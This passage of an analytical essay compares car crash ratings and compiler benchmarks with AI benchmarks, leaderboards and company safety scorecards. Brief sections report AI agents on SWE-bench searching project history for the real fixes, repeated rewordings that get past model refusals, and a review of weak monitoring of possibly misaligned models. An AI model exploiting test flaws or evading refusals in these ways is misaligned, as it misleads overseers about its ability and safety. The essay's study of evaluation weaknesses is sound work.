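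It is harder to show that publishing the ratings caused cars to improve. In Kahane's data, the share of cars with poor scores fell from 49% for the 1979 to 1982 models to 9% for the 1987 to 1991 models, and drivers' risk of death in head-on collisions fell by 24%. Kahane did not try to estimate how much of these declines was due to NHTSA's programme. Global NCAP credits Euro NCAP with helping to save more than 78,000 lives, but this is an estimate of car-occupant deaths prevented between 1998 and 2015, when safety laws were also becoming stricter. The small overlap test provides better evidence of causation, because engineers changed specific parts of their cars soon after it began.

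### The small overlap test

By 2012 almost every new car earned a good rating in the IIHS moderate overlap test. People were still dying in these cars, and about a quarter of the frontal crashes that caused death or serious injury involved only a front corner, as when a car clips a tree or utility pole. IIHS therefore added a test in which 25% of the car's width hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. The impact misses most of the structure that normally absorbs the energy of a frontal crash.

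IIHS started with 11 luxury and near-luxury cars. WGBH (2012) lists two as good, one as acceptable, four as marginal and four as poor. The four poor cars were a Mercedes, an Audi and two Lexus models. The companies that made the 11 cars had skilled engineers, but most of the cars did badly once the testers moved the barrier towards the corner.

The Volvo S60 was one of the two cars rated good, and Cicchino (2012), in *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test*, examined whether the result affected sales. At 158 dealerships, S60 sales rose by 41% between the week before the announcement and the week after, while sales of all Volvos rose by 18%. The week before was slow, so these figures exaggerate the effect, and the S60's share of Volvo sales is a better measure. At the dealers with four weeks of figures, that share rose from 31% over the two weeks before the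 week of the announcement to 40% over the next two weeks. This is good evidence that some buyers noticed the result, but it does not show how long they remembered it.

Manufacturers reacted quickly. By June 2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating. *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* (Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues, 2014) compared eight models before and after a redesign. Engineers had reinforced the cabin in every model, and the structure was pushed 6 to 45 cm less far into it. But a stiffer car can stop more abruptly, and some designs threw the dummy further sideways. In three cases the belts and airbags were not adapted well enough to the new structure, and the measured injury risk rose.

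IIHS had crash-tested only the driver's side, because many drivers travel without a passenger. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side tests of seven small SUVs that all had good ratings for the driver's side. One would have earned a good rating for the passenger, three acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The RAV4's structure pushed into the cabin 33 cm further on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the passenger's door opened.

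Some difference between the sides is natural because the supports for the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's side, but this bracing was probably not the main reason here. IIHS ran its older moderate overlap test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and another of the SUVs, and both did well. Manufacturers sell many of these models worldwide, and testers in countries that drive on the left hit the opposite side. No other organisation ran the small overlap test, so manufacturers had less reason to protect both sides equally in that kind of crash.

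This resembles the multitask problem of Holmström and Milgrom, in which people put their effort into the task that earns the reward. It was not gaming in the usual sense, because drivers were safer, and IIHS had even encouraged companies to fix the driver's side first if that was quicker. IIHS had already avoided the problem in its roof test. Mays, writing for Cars.com, explains that IIHS picks which side of the roof to test at random, so companies have to strengthen both.

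In 2017, IIHS added a separate passenger-side rating to its small overlap test and made an acceptable or good result a condition of its top award for 2018. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) reported that no car in the first group had a poor or marginal structure. The comparison with the 2016 group is imperfect because the vehicles were of different kinds. But five of seven small SUVs that IIHS tested in 2018 earned good ratings, according to FenderBender (2018), a trade magazine.

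IIHS did not have time to test every car that might qualify, so it let manufacturers run the passenger-side test themselves if the car already had a good driver-side rating. Manufacturers had to follow the IIHS procedure and send in the video and data. IIHS staff assigned the rating and repeated some tests to check the results. This approach makes a programme cheaper to run and keeps the grading independent, but it depends on the grader repeating enough tests to discourage cheating.

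*IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) estimated that drivers of cars with good driver-side ratings were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with poor ones. The estimate covers all frontal crashes because federal records do not identify small overlap crashes. If small overlap crashes caused a quarter of the deaths and better-rated designs helped only in those crashes, a 12% overall reduction would mean a reduction of about 48% in small overlap crashes. Cars with good ratings tend to be newer, so other improvements may explain part of the difference.

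### When almost every car earns top marks

When companies improve their products to earn a better rating, most products eventually score well and the rating no longer distinguishes between them. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, calculated that 30% of the 1979 models NHTSA tested earned four or five stars for protecting the driver, compared with 88% of 2003 models. GAO warned in 2005 that the programme gave carmakers little reason to improve further and buyers little help in choosing. Scorecards that test AI models can reach this point much faster.

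Saturation was partly a success, because cars with more stars protected people better. Testers usually respond to it by making the rating harder. NHTSA did this for 2011 models, and average ratings fell although the cars were no less safe. IIHS added a back-seat dummy to its moderate overlap test. Almost every car had been earning a good rating in the old version, but IIHS's *News releases* for late 2023 report that three of four large pickups earned poor ratings in the new one.

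Changing the test makes old and new ratings hard to compare. The Fiat Punto earned five stars for protecting adults in 2005, but when Euro NCAP tested it again in 2017 under much stricter rules, it earned none. Fiat was still selling the car, and a buyer who saw only the old rating would have thought it was one of the safest. Euro NCAP now treats a rating as expired after six years, so that buyers can see an old result no longer meets current standards and companies cannot rely on it forever.

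Euro NCAP changed its protocols again for 2026. It now scores a car in four stages: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and safety after a crash. It also uses computer simulations to check that the car protects people of different sizes in crashes of different severity. Simulating another crash costs far less than destroying another car, so Euro NCAP can test more cases, which makes it harder to tune a car to one dummy at one speed. Euro NCAP spent more than €160 million on testing about 1,800 cars in its first 20 years, or roughly €89,000 per car, not counting the cars themselves.

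### People and crashes the ratings leave out

Most crash ratings concern the people inside the car. NHTSA's list of test procedures in 2025 included none for pedestrians. Euro NCAP has tested pedestrian protection from the start, but for years it published the result separately from the stars for adult occupants. Companies improved their occupant ratings and largely neglected their pedestrian ratings. The European Commission reported that only one car had earned four stars for protecting pedestrians and fewer than 7% had earned three, when five stars for occupants had become typical. The Commission expected real progress only once the law required it. Publishing the pedestrian rating was not enough to make companies improve it when buyers cared mainly about their own safety. In 2009 Euro NCAP began to include pedestrian protection in a single overall rating, so a company could no longer neglect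 it and keep the top score.

The frontal ratings also leave out the weight of the other vehicle. Hitting a fixed barrier is like hitting an identical car head-on at the same speed. If a 1,200 kg car and an 1,800 kg car collide head-on, each travelling at 56 km/h, the wreckage moves in the heavier car's direction at about 11 km/h. The lighter car's velocity therefore changes by 67 km/h and the heavier car's by 45 km/h, compared with 56 km/h for either car against the barrier.

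For this reason, NHTSA tells buyers to compare frontal ratings only between vehicles within 250 pounds (113 kg) of each other. Buyers can compare side ratings across all weights because the same moving barrier hits every car. The warning helps buyers use the ratings correctly, but a heavier car's rating still does not reflect the danger it poses to other people. GAO noted that this omission had become more serious as Americans bought more large pickups and SUVs.

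A car's crash test rating may not apply to the version a customer buys. The Independent's *NCAP stars lose their sparkle* describes a basic version of the five-star Renault Modus that lacked curtain airbags. Six of the seven dealers the newspaper asked said this version was a five-star car too. Renault's spokesman said the basic version would almost certainly have had the airbags if Euro NCAP had insisted on testing it.

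### Whether an AI test can work like a crash test

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators are wrong to treat AI safety benchmarks as if they were crash tests. If a car survives an impact at 100 km/h, engineers can expect it to survive a slower one, because they understand the physics of how speed and the car's construction affect the result. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI models, so a good score on some requests doesn't guarantee a good score on others, even if they look almost the same.

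They tested this with 160 dangerous requests from an existing safety benchmark. They wrote each request in 20 ways, changing details such as capital letters and punctuation but not the meaning, and sent all the versions to 11 models. Another AI model judged whether each of the 35,200 responses was a proper refusal. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points depending on the version, and for one by as much as 20. Some models refused a request in one format and answered it in another.

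Part of this variation could be chance, since the highest and lowest of 20 scores will differ somewhat anyway. But for a typical model, about a quarter of the comparisons between two formats showed a statistically significant difference, compared with the 5% that chance alone would produce. All 11 models were small compared with frontier models, so the effect may differ in those. Testing each request in many formats and reporting the spread, as this experiment did, is one way to improve a benchmark.

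Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that regulators should not rely on benchmarks. They would require human oversight and audits of what the system does in practice for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, and clear warnings to users for low-risk uses.

Physics alone did not make crash ratings trustworthy. Engineers understood the physics of collisions in 2012, but cars with good ratings in tests at 40% overlap still failed at 25%. Cars that did well with the barrier on the left also failed when IIHS moved it to the right. People learned how far the ratings applied by comparing them with deaths on the road, a method that requires good records of harm but no theory of how the product works. Kahane noted that most of the crashes in his study differed from the test in speed, angle or the people involved, so the correlation between scores and deaths meant that the scores were informative about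 crashes well beyond the type tested.

Researchers could do the same for AI by checking whether models with better scores cause less harm in ordinary use. For common harms, this could be quicker than it was for cars, because developers can examine a sample drawn from many millions of conversations. If a benchmark repeatedly predicted which models did less harm, it would be useful to buyers even if nobody could explain why it worked.

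The reply is weaker for rare and severe harms. Nobody would want to validate a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons by waiting for attacks. The United States keeps a record of every fatal crash on its roads, and nothing similar exists for AI. Even with these records, researchers took 15 years to produce Kahane's study, nine to publish the first results for the IIHS ratings and 11 for the small overlap test. A company may replace an AI model within a year, and the relationship between score and harm may not hold for the new one.

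Unlike cars in accidents, AI models also face people who look for their weaknesses. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request in 95% of possible wordings. Someone who tries 20 wordings, each with an independent 5% chance of success, has a 64% chance of getting an answer. A model can therefore have a high average score but offer poor protection against deliberate misuse.

Crash ratings have helped people choose safer cars without guaranteeing that any car was safe. An AI rating could likewise help people choose safer models, for harms that are common enough to check against ordinary use. Stanovsky and colleagues therefore go too far in rejecting benchmarks altogether, but they are right that a benchmark cannot certify a model as safe. Physics lets engineers extend a crash result to lower speeds, and a benchmark result cannot be extended in that way.

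## Computer benchmarks and AI leaderboards

A computer benchmark is a program or set of programs run on different machines to compare their speed. A carmaker usually has to change the car to do better in a crash test, but a computer maker can often raise a benchmark score by changing only software. Much of this tuning happens in the compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a particular processor. Better compilers make most programs faster, but engineers can also write a compiler that speeds up one well-known benchmark and little else. Benchmark organizers have spent almost forty years trying to reward general improvements without rewarding this narrow tuning, and the organizers of AI leaderboards now face a similar problem.

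### How compilers defeated Dhrystone

In 1984 Reinhold Weicker, an engineer at Siemens, published a short program called Dhrystone. It repeated a typical mix of operations, and a computer's score was the number of repetitions per second. Computer makers had been advertising millions of instructions per second, which was a poor way to compare computers because an instruction on one processor could do much more work than one on another.

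The Dhrystone benchmark calculated some values that it never used. Compilers often remove such calculations, so they began to skip parts of the test. *Dhrystone Benchmark* (Weicker, 1988) described a new version that printed the values at the end, which forced compilers to calculate them. Compiler developers had not necessarily set out to cheat, since removing unused calculations is good for any program, but it helped Dhrystone more than it helped ordinary software.

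Other gains came from the way Dhrystone handled text. *Understanding Variations in Dhrystone Performance* (Weicker, 1989) reported that one computer spent 23% of its time on the test copying and comparing text, and a newer processor 34%. A compiler could reduce this time by assuming that every piece of text had a convenient length and position in memory. The assumption held in Dhrystone but would have caused errors in other programs. Users reported that some compilers had a setting that made this assumption, though Weicker could not confirm it.

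Dhrystone also had nobody to enforce its rules. Weiss (2002), in *Dhrystone Benchmark*, complained that companies could quote a score without naming the version of the test or the compiler. Weiss was not neutral, having worked for a laboratory that certified scores on a competing benchmark. But the laboratory also checked the scores of two processors, from ARM and MIPS, and found that both companies had followed the rules. After adjustment for clock speed, the processors scored 1.35 and 1.37, although only one of them had special circuits for multiplication and division. Dhrystone scores could therefore hide differences that mattered to buyers even when companies followed the rules.

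### Why rival companies built a shared test

In 1988 four computer and processor makers, Apollo, Hewlett-Packard, MIPS and Sun, founded the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) with the help of a trade newspaper. Dixit writes in *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks* that the lack of common tests had caused trouble for hardware and software designers as well as customers. SPEC quotes John Mashey, one of its founders, as saying that engineers were "sick of being hassled with dumb benchmarks".

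SPEC's first suite, released in 1989, had ten programs, most of them real software such as a compiler and a circuit simulator. Engineers from competing companies met for five days at a time to make the programs run on every member's machines. Each program's score was the time it took on an old reference computer, a VAX-11/780, divided by the time it took on the computer being tested. The overall score was the geometric mean of the ten scores (the tenth root of their product).

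The companies ran the tests themselves, and still do. The rules for SPEC's 2017 suites do not let testers change the programs except in very limited circumstances (SPEC, 2020). Testers must describe the hardware, compiler and settings in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test, and customers must be able to obtain the same components. Testers run each program three times and report the median, or twice and report the slower time, so they cannot pick the fastest run.

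A SPEC committee, rather than an independent auditor, reviews results before they appear on SPEC's website. Companies may also publish results elsewhere without this review, but they must follow SPEC's rules or label the figures as estimates. The system relies heavily on disclosure, which lets a suspicious competitor buy the same machine and check the score.

### The program that ran 730 times as fast

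One program in the 1989 suite, matrix300, only multiplied large grids of numbers. It spent 99% of its time on a single line of code, according to a textbook supplement, *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*.

Several companies bought or developed compiler technology to speed up that line. A processor can reach a small part of its memory, the cache, much faster than the rest. The technique, called blocking, reordered the calculation so that the processor did as much work as possible on the numbers already in the cache before fetching more. On an IBM computer, blocking made matrix300 run more than nine times as fast as before, reaching 730 times the speed of the reference machine. Eight of the other nine programs barely changed, running at between about 30 and 140 times the reference machine's speed.

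The geometric mean limited the damage. Suppose a computer runs all ten programs 80 times as fast as the reference machine, and a new compiler raises matrix300 alone to 730:

| Way of combining the ten results | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 80 | 145 | 81% |
| Geometric mean | 80 | 100 | 25% |

A 25% increase was still misleading for a customer whose own programs would run no faster. Companies could also report a separate score for the six programs that relied on calculations with decimals, and the same change would have raised that score by about 45%.

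Blocking was a real advance, and Case, in *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released*, called it legitimate and useful in many settings. Case blamed the weight that the suite gave to one unusual program. In the simple model of scores, blocking increased true quality a little and test-specific gain a lot. Banning it would have discouraged good engineering, so SPEC replaced the test. The 1992 suites had 20 programs and left out matrix300. Their programs also read data from files, because matrix300 had contained its own data and a good optimizing compiler could do most of the calculation before timing began.

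Under the new suites, one IBM computer's floating-point score fell by 40% and a Sun computer's fell by 17%, so the IBM's score relative to the Sun's dropped by 28%. Not all of this drop was due to matrix300, since SPEC had also added many other programs. Case noted that companies kept quoting their old scores because these were usually higher.

### Telling a good optimisation from a trick

SPEC's next problem was a program called eqntott, which spent about 80% of its time in one small loop. SPEC knew this when it kept the program for 1992, but nobody could see how to make the loop much faster. Compiler engineers then found several ways, such as fetching two or four small numbers from memory at once instead of one at a time. If these changes made the loop four times as fast, the whole program would take 40% of its original time (20% for the loop and 20% for everything else), and its score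 would be two and a half times as high.

In *An Example of Benchmark Obsolescence*, Weicker (1995), by then a senior figure at SPEC, explained why it was hard to say which of these changes were unfair. A technique that helps many programs can produce a suspiciously high score on one of them. He proposed asking instead whether the compiler still produces correct results for all other programs, and whether it also speeds up programs that are similar but not identical to the benchmark. An outside engineer had written several near-copies of eqntott to answer the second question. SPEC's members disagreed about whether the organisation should judge individual techniques, but they agreed to stop using programs that spent so much time in one part of their code.

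They also agreed to keep changing the tests. In *SPEC Discusses the History & Reasoning Behind SPEC95*, Reilly (1995) hoped that frequent updates would encourage general improvements. SPEC replaced its processor benchmarks in 1992 and 1995, but the 2017 suites had no successor until 2026, which left companies nine years to study them.

Another defence was to publish two scores. For the base score, testers must use the same compiler settings for every program in a suite, with some allowance for different programming languages. For the peak score, they can choose the best settings for each program. SPEC adopted this split during the life of the 1992 suites, after Hewlett-Packard proposed it. Tech Monitor reported that any company publishing a peak score would have to publish a base score too. SPEC said the baseline rules were meant to limit "esoteric compiler technology". The base score is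 closer to the performance a customer gets without much effort, and the difference between the two scores shows how much a company gained by tuning each program separately.

### The Intel results of 2024

In February 2024 SPEC added a warning to more than 2,600 results from computers with Intel processors. It had ruled that Intel's compiler used prior knowledge of the code and data in one benchmark, xalancbmk, to make an optimisation with "narrow applicability". Xalancbmk, one of ten programs in its suite, converts documents from one format to another. SPEC said it would publish no more results that used the optimisation, but it left the old ones online for reference.

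TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* cites an estimate that the optimisation raised overall scores by about 9% in speed tests, which measure how fast a computer completes one task, and 4% in throughput tests, which measure how many tasks it can complete in a given time. The overall score is a geometric mean of ten results, so a small rise in it can reflect a large change in one of them. If xalancbmk was the only program affected, its score must have been multiplied by about 2.4 in the speed tests (1.09^10) and 1.5 in the throughput tests (1.04^10).

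ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* supports this explanation. It compares a server with an affected result to one with a newer, faster Intel chip of almost the same design. The newer server used a version of the compiler without the optimisation. It scored higher on nine of the ten programs but much lower on xalancbmk.

The rules for base scores did not prevent this. One of the flagged results was a base score of 282, which SPEC (2023) had published for an xFusion server. Without the estimated 4%, it would have been about 271. The base rules stop a tester from choosing special settings for one program, but this optimisation was part of the compiler, so the tester could apply the same settings to all ten programs and still get a large gain on only one. A server maker might not have known about the optimisation.

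The warning also came late, after the xFusion result had been online for ten months and Intel had removed the optimisation from newer versions of the compiler. Intel told TechRadar that it respected the decision and was focused on performance in real workloads. Volkswagen was fined, but Intel faced no fine from SPEC, whose main power is to refuse or annotate results. SPEC could at least find the affected results because its rules required every tester to name the compiler and its version.

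### A stricter rule in 2026

Under SPEC's 2017 rules, companies had to use methods that improved performance for a wider class of programs than the benchmarks. SPEC admitted that it was sometimes hard to tell exactly which methods qualified. SPEC (2026) released new suites in May 2026, and their rules ban any "benchmark special", a method tuned so narrowly to a SPEC program that it would not reasonably apply to independently written software.

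SPEC now applies objective tests before using judgement. A method counts as a benchmark special if it recognises a SPEC program by its name or other identifying details, if the compiler contains parts of the program, or if the method depends on information that could only have come from the benchmark. A company can defend a method by showing that it makes part of at least one real, independently written program more than 1.75% faster. To show this, the company must compare the median of ten runs with the method on with the median of ten runs with it off. If the tests conflict or are inconclusive, SPEC considers less precise signs, such as whether the method helps other kinds of code.

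These tests are much easier to apply than a general demand for fairness, and they put part of the burden on the company. However, they do not ensure that the gain on the benchmark is typical. An optimisation that made one real program 2% faster and a SPEC program 50% faster could pass if it did not rely on forbidden information. SPEC would therefore still have to limit each program's weight and replace programs that companies had learned to exploit.

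### When an AI model has already seen the test

Compiler engineers had to study a benchmark before they could tune for it, but an AI model can learn one by accident. Developers train models on huge amounts of web text, which includes posts and discussions of test questions. This is called data contamination. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60% of questions like those in a test, and has memorised the answers to a random 20% of the test itself. It will score 68%, because it gets all of the memorised questions right and 60% of the others.

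One way to detect contamination is to test models on new problems that closely resemble the old ones, much like the near-copies of eqntott. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote new school arithmetic problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a popular benchmark. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones or similar material. The leading models did about equally well on both, so a high score on a benchmark that is available on the web is not necessarily inflated.

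AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, can also find and exploit flaws in a test without being told about them. SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix real bugs in public software projects. In 2025 researchers found that some agents had searched a project's stored history and found the programmers' later fix. The benchmark's maintainers then removed this later history. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test, partly because it had found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. Removing answers from the test environment does not help if a model has already learned them in training.

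### Choosing the best of 27 versions

Chatbot Arena compares models on whatever users ask instead of a fixed set of questions. Two anonymous models answer each request, and the user votes for the better answer. The site then calculates ratings that account for the strength of each model's opponents. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests, excluding ties.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* examined about 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers, between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that Meta had as many as 27 private versions on the site in a single month before releasing its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had entered its own models and believed the site was showing them too rarely. They therefore had a reason to look for unfairness, but they disclosed this and checked most of their claims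 against data.

In the earlier example, where random errors had a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten equally good versions scored about 15 points too high on average. With 27 versions, the best scores about 20 points too high on average. Each version has a 97.7% chance of an error below +20 points, so the chance that all 27 errors are below +20 is 0.977^27, or about 54%. Almost half the time, then, at least one version will score more than 20 points too high.

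A model with a 20-point advantage should win only about 53% of its contests, so users would hardly notice it. But a 20-point bias is enough to put a model ahead of a rival that is really 15 points better. The bias grows slowly with the number of versions, and the best of 100 would score only about 25 points too high.

The study's own simulation gave a much larger effect, with ten versions raising the best score by about 100 points. Random errors of 10 points cannot explain this, so the versions would have to differ widely in how much voters liked them. In that case, the developer has partly found a better model, at least by the voters' standards. It may not be more accurate or more useful, because a version can win votes with a friendlier style.

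The leaderboard's operators disputed the study, replying that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for, and that they published a score only for the model a developer released, so a company could not just report its highest test result. This answers part of the criticism. If the site rates the released model only on new votes, the lucky error disappears. If it combines the old votes with an equal number of new ones, the expected error in the example falls from 20 points to 10. However, new votes do not remove the advantage of having tried 27 versions to learn what voters like, and a small developer may not be able to afford that many.

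The version on the leaderboard also has to be the one that people can use. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 that it had customised to appeal to voters and that differed from the model it released. The leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer and that they were updating their policies. SPEC addresses the same problem by requiring that customers can obtain the tested components.

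### Who gets the votes

Developers can also learn from the requests and votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data from the site and Google 19.2%, while the developers of 83 models with published weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) together received 29.7%. Some companies' models appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, about ten times the highest share for models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory.

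To measure how much this data helped, the researchers trained models on mixtures containing different shares of it. As the share of data from the site rose from zero to 70%, a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This is not necessarily gaming, because training on real users' requests could make a model more useful to those users. But the result shows that a company with more of the data could gain a large advantage on the leaderboard, even if its models had not improved for other purposes.

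The study also found that 205 of the 243 models had stopped appearing in contests, although the site officially listed only 47 as retired. This can make ratings unreliable, because the calculation needs enough contests to connect every model with the others, directly or through shared opponents. If users' requests change over time, the rating of a model that left early may no longer be comparable with those of newer models.

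The researchers recommended that the site permanently publish the score of every version a developer submits, and suggested a limit of three private versions at a time. They accepted that private testing has legitimate uses, such as trying out a model before its release. Even with a limit of three, if scores had errors of 10 points, the best of three equally good versions would score about 8 points too high on average, and the developer could submit three more the following month. Publishing every score would help readers more than the limit, because they could see how many versions a company had tested and how much the scores varied. The same rule would be useful for safety leaderboards, where a company could otherwise keep testing versions until one happened to look safe.

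## Scorecards that grade AI companies

Three scorecards that grade AI companies instead of their models have had more than one edition. At least one led companies to publish more, but there is much less evidence that any has made a company's practices safer.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest of the three. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its first Index in 2024. The fourth edition, from July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains.

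| Domain | Indicators | Example of what graders consider |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Whether independent experts tested the model before release |
| Current harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks, serious incidents and military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Whether the company has set measurable limits on risk |
| Existential safety | 4 | Whether it has a credible plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
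| Governance and accountability | 4 | Whether employees can safely report concerns |
| Information sharing | 10 | Whether it publishes the standing instructions it gives its models |

A safety framework is a company's published policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models.

The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026, including research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company 35 questions on subjects that companies rarely discuss in public, such as whistleblowing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

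Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. They decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, then averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and averaged the six domains. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

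Every domain has the same weight, so an indicator counts for more in a domain with fewer indicators. If reviewers treat the indicators within a domain equally, each of the four on existential safety is worth about 4.2% of the overall score, and each of the ten on information sharing about 1.7%.

### Why the scores are hard to compare over time

The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), came out in December 2025.

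| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) |

The scores of the top three companies hardly changed. OpenAI dropped a grade because its score fell by 0.03, which took it just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. (One passage in the summer edition still gives it a C+.)

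A single reviewer could cause a change of that size. In winter, the institute required at least three grades for each domain. If one of three reviewers lowered a company's grade in one domain by a full letter, the company's overall score would fall by 0.056 (1 ÷ 3 ÷ 6). With seven reviewers, it would fall by 0.024.

An overall score can also stay stable while domain grades change more. Anthropic's grade fell from B to C+ for risk assessment and from A- to B+ for information sharing, but rose in the other four domains.

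Unlike duty, the AI Safety Index has no fixed unit that would let readers compare figures from different years. Between the winter and summer editions, the institute added indicators for serious incidents and military use, and two of the eight reviewers left while one joined. The institute also gave the reviewers information on new American state laws, which may have raised their expectations. The winter edition had already dropped two tests of resistance to attack because nobody could repeat them on the newest models.

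The institute keeps most indicators the same and asks reviewers to apply absolute standards instead of ranking the companies. But a C+ still depends on what reviewers think a company should be doing, and they may reasonably expect more as models become more capable. Anthropic could therefore have improved its practices and received the same score.

The larger changes are more likely to be meaningful, but they are hard to interpret. Between the two editions, xAI's score fell by almost half, and the company failed to answer the survey for the first time since the first edition. Meta answered in summer after not answering in winter, and its score rose. Answering the survey is one of the indicators, and the answers give reviewers more to credit, so some of the change at both companies may reflect how much they told the institute.

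### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only disclosure. Researchers at Stanford and other universities check which of 100 items each company discloses, such as how much computing power it used to train its main model. A company's score is the number of items for which it has disclosed enough. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes all three editions.

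| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers' search of public material |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies, researchers' search for six |

Counting disclosures takes less judgement than giving a letter grade, but these averages are not comparable across editions either. The first two editions used the same 100 items, but in 2024 companies wrote reports for the researchers and could reveal new information in them, which accounts for much of the increase. The researchers then rewrote the list for 2025 and scored several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. xAI tied for the lowest score, at 14.

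The new companies do not explain all of the fall in 2025, because six companies scored in both years also lost points. Mistral lost 37, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. The new items may have been harder to satisfy, so the clearest evidence of a real decline comes from following a single item over time. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

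IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can disclose almost everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and it may have less to lose than OpenAI if rivals learn how it trains its models. Companies that made the effort to prepare their own reports also scored considerably higher than those whose information the researchers had to find.

### Ratings of safety frameworks

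SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, rates companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the greatest risk it is willing to accept. The graders scored each criterion from 0% to 100% and gave firm promises more credit than phrases such as "we may consider".

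Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and the median company 18%. Cohere came last with 8%. These scores are lower than they would be against a standard based on current practice, because the criteria describe what older industries do after decades of experience. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

SaferAI makes this kind of copying easier by publishing the reasons for all 780 scores, with quotations from the frameworks and suggested improvements. A company can see which rival's wording earned a higher score and copy it, much as a Cornish engineer could see from the duty reports whom to copy.

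Written commitments are much easier to copy than engines, however, and a company may not do what it has written. The AI company xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing them. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five with the most capable models. Stelling and colleagues suggest that ambitious promises may be easier to make for companies that face less pressure to carry them out.

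G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. A company that takes advice from its graders will probably write a framework that fits their criteria, even if the graders don't favour it.

SaferAI's scores are not fully comparable over time either, because its first ratings, in 2024, also covered research papers and other documents. But the 2025 study measured the effect of individual edits. Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold partly by whether AI could, for example, double the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024. A later version referred only to "historical rates", and SaferAI lowered the score. SaferAI also lowered xAI's score after the company replaced a promise of outside safety testing with a statement that it "may" share information with outside testers.

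### Disclosure and safety

A company can get a low grade because it does little about safety or because it reveals little about what it does. The Future of Life Institute admits that it struggles to tell the two cases apart and has to assume that companies' official reports are true. It cannot assess how well companies protect their models from theft, for example, because they rarely publish the details.

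Companies can also draw criticism by being open. In the summer survey, only OpenAI explained how its outside testing related to its own staff's use of new models. Its answer showed that some testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute then told OpenAI to assess risks earlier. Other companies may have done the same or worse without giving the reviewers anything specific to criticise.

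The best evidence on what public documents leave out comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and the risks they pose. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assesses Anthropic's internal report on whether its models might cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR still thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

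Anthropic publishes more about safety than most of its rivals, but graders who relied on its public report would have formed too favourable a view of its monitoring. The METR reviewers saw only the internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, although it did neither.

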